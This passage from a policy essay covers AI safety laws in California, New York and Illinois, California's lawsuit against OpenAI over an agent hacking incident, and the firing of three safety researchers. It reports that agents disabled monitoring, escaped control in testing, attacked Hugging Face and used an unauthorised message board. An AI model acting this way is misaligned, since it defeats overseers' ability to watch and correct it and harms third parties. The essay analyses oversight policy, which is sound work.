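These rules inadvertently put companies that make precise promises at greater legal risk, because a promise of "appropriate testing" is almost impossible to break, unlike a promise to test every model once a month. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* may help a little, because it requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California asks only how they approach it. Requiring developers to disclose a list of numbers, such as pass marks and test scores, would help more.

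### California sues OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026 under two older areas of law, unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) explains that a public nuisance must affect a community or a considerable number of people.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that its safety promises were deceptive. He calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026) and blames a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. His office also says OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about other incidents.

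He described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK explains that, according to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, so the figure does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI company had identified. In Broadband Breakfast's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. He said the company would keep working constructively with Attorney General Rob Bonta's office. No court had ruled on the state's claims when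 it filed the case.

The public evidence supports some of the allegations better than others. OpenAI had several warnings in the six weeks before the attack, which helps Bonta argue that the attack was foreseeable. To prove deception, he will have to compare particular statements with what OpenAI knew when it made them. The nuisance claim looks harder to prove, because the known damage was limited and the state has to rely largely on the harm that unsafe testing could do.

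Bonta wants a court order, the return of profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the order would make OpenAI set up monitoring and secure places to test its models. The size of the fines would depend on what counts as a violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if each of 80 incidents counted as one, or $2.5 billion if each of a million misled customers did.

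Pusateri's complaint that OpenAI was singled out is a weak defence, since other companies' failures do not excuse OpenAI's. But it does raise a problem for disclosure, because if the most open company is sued first, others may disclose less. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from OpenAI, and Bonta cites the company's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring.

Aviation offers a partial model for encouraging developers to disclose their mistakes. American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA since 1976, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. AI regulators could similarly reduce penalties for developers who report problems promptly and raise them for those who conceal them, while preserving the right to sue over serious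 harm.

### What employees can reveal

Employees can disclose what their company does not. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using an unauthorised message board, weeks before anyone outside the company knew about it.

California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or about a breach of the law. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must send them monthly updates. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

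California's law also helps employees in court, where employers usually hold most of the evidence about why they dismissed someone. An employee must first show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee anyway.

Neither California nor Illinois includes outside assessors among the people these employees may safely tell. So an employee who gives METR confidential information without permission may have no protection under these rules, even if METR is investigating the problem that worries the employee.

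### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. At least two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. On 1 October the company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Geo News also mentions an allegation that they had shared confidential material with an outside safety organisation.

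The researchers give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation. In posts quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

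Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three fired researchers asked the company to keep working with outside researchers. Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026) reports that they also denied being the source of a news article about security concerns.

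OpenAI replied on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". In the statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It agreed with the researchers that monitoring is important and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

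Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said publicly what information it says the three mishandled. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can raise a serious concern and also break a confidentiality rule. The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut ties with METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November, which is good evidence against that fear but little evidence of why it dismissed them.

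Whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals could discourage other employees from talking to outside safety groups. Wang wrote that staff who work closely with these groups "could be next, without being told why". If employees do not know which conversation broke the rules, they are safest avoiding such conversations altogether. OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it reportedly dismissed two other researchers over alleged leaks (Silicon UK, *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*).

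A company needs to protect secrets, and assessors would get less access if every employee could decide alone what to share. Clear written rules would help both the company and the assessors. OpenAI could list what staff may tell an assessor and let an independent lawyer review any staff dismissal that involves an assessor. The lawyer could read the confidential evidence and publish only a conclusion.

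### The case against mandatory checks

Opponents of mandatory checks worry about the cost. METR's study of one question at Anthropic took one person about half a year. If a full audit needed 20 studies of that size, at $500,000 per person-year, it would cost $5 million. That is 1% of revenue for the smallest company that Illinois covers and 0.025% for a company with revenue of $20 billion. The leading developers could easily afford that, but the cost is a good reason to keep exempting small ones.

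Different rules in different states add to the expense. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe "an emerging patchwork" and note that the Trump administration strongly opposed such state laws. An executive order had already threatened states with lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The three laws share most of their wording, which reduces the burden of complying with all of them. Each also lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state has approved one. A single national law would be simpler, and preferable if it were not much weaker.

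A more serious objection is that nobody yet knows which tests a law should require. Even Anthropic stopped specifying some of its test methods in its policy, and a legislature would be slower than a company to change such requirements. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required extensive testing and a way to shut models down. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* attributes the veto to fears for the state's competitiveness in AI.

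SB 53 requires developers to describe their own tests instead of prescribing fixed ones. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* presents this as a way to gather evidence for later regulation without freezing the technology. This seems a sensible start, but it lets each developer set its own standard. Lawmakers could require developers to answer certain questions without dictating the test, for example by having each developer state its pass mark before it sees the results.

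Checks can also turn into paperwork. The people who wrote the Nimrod aircraft's safety case produced the required document but missed the fire hazards. An auditor would make the same kind of mistake by only confirming that a company has a monitoring policy. To learn whether the policy works, the auditor could secretly set off an alert and time the response. The Illinois law requires a detailed assessment of internal controls, which could include such tests but doesn't have to.

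The last objection is that checks slow down learning, because a developer discovers some faults only when people use its model. This is a strong argument against requiring official approval for every release, but it hardly applies to the three state laws, which let a developer publish its report on the same day as the model and release the model without anyone's permission. Official approval would make more sense for models that might help someone build a weapon, because the first sign of a fault could be an attack.
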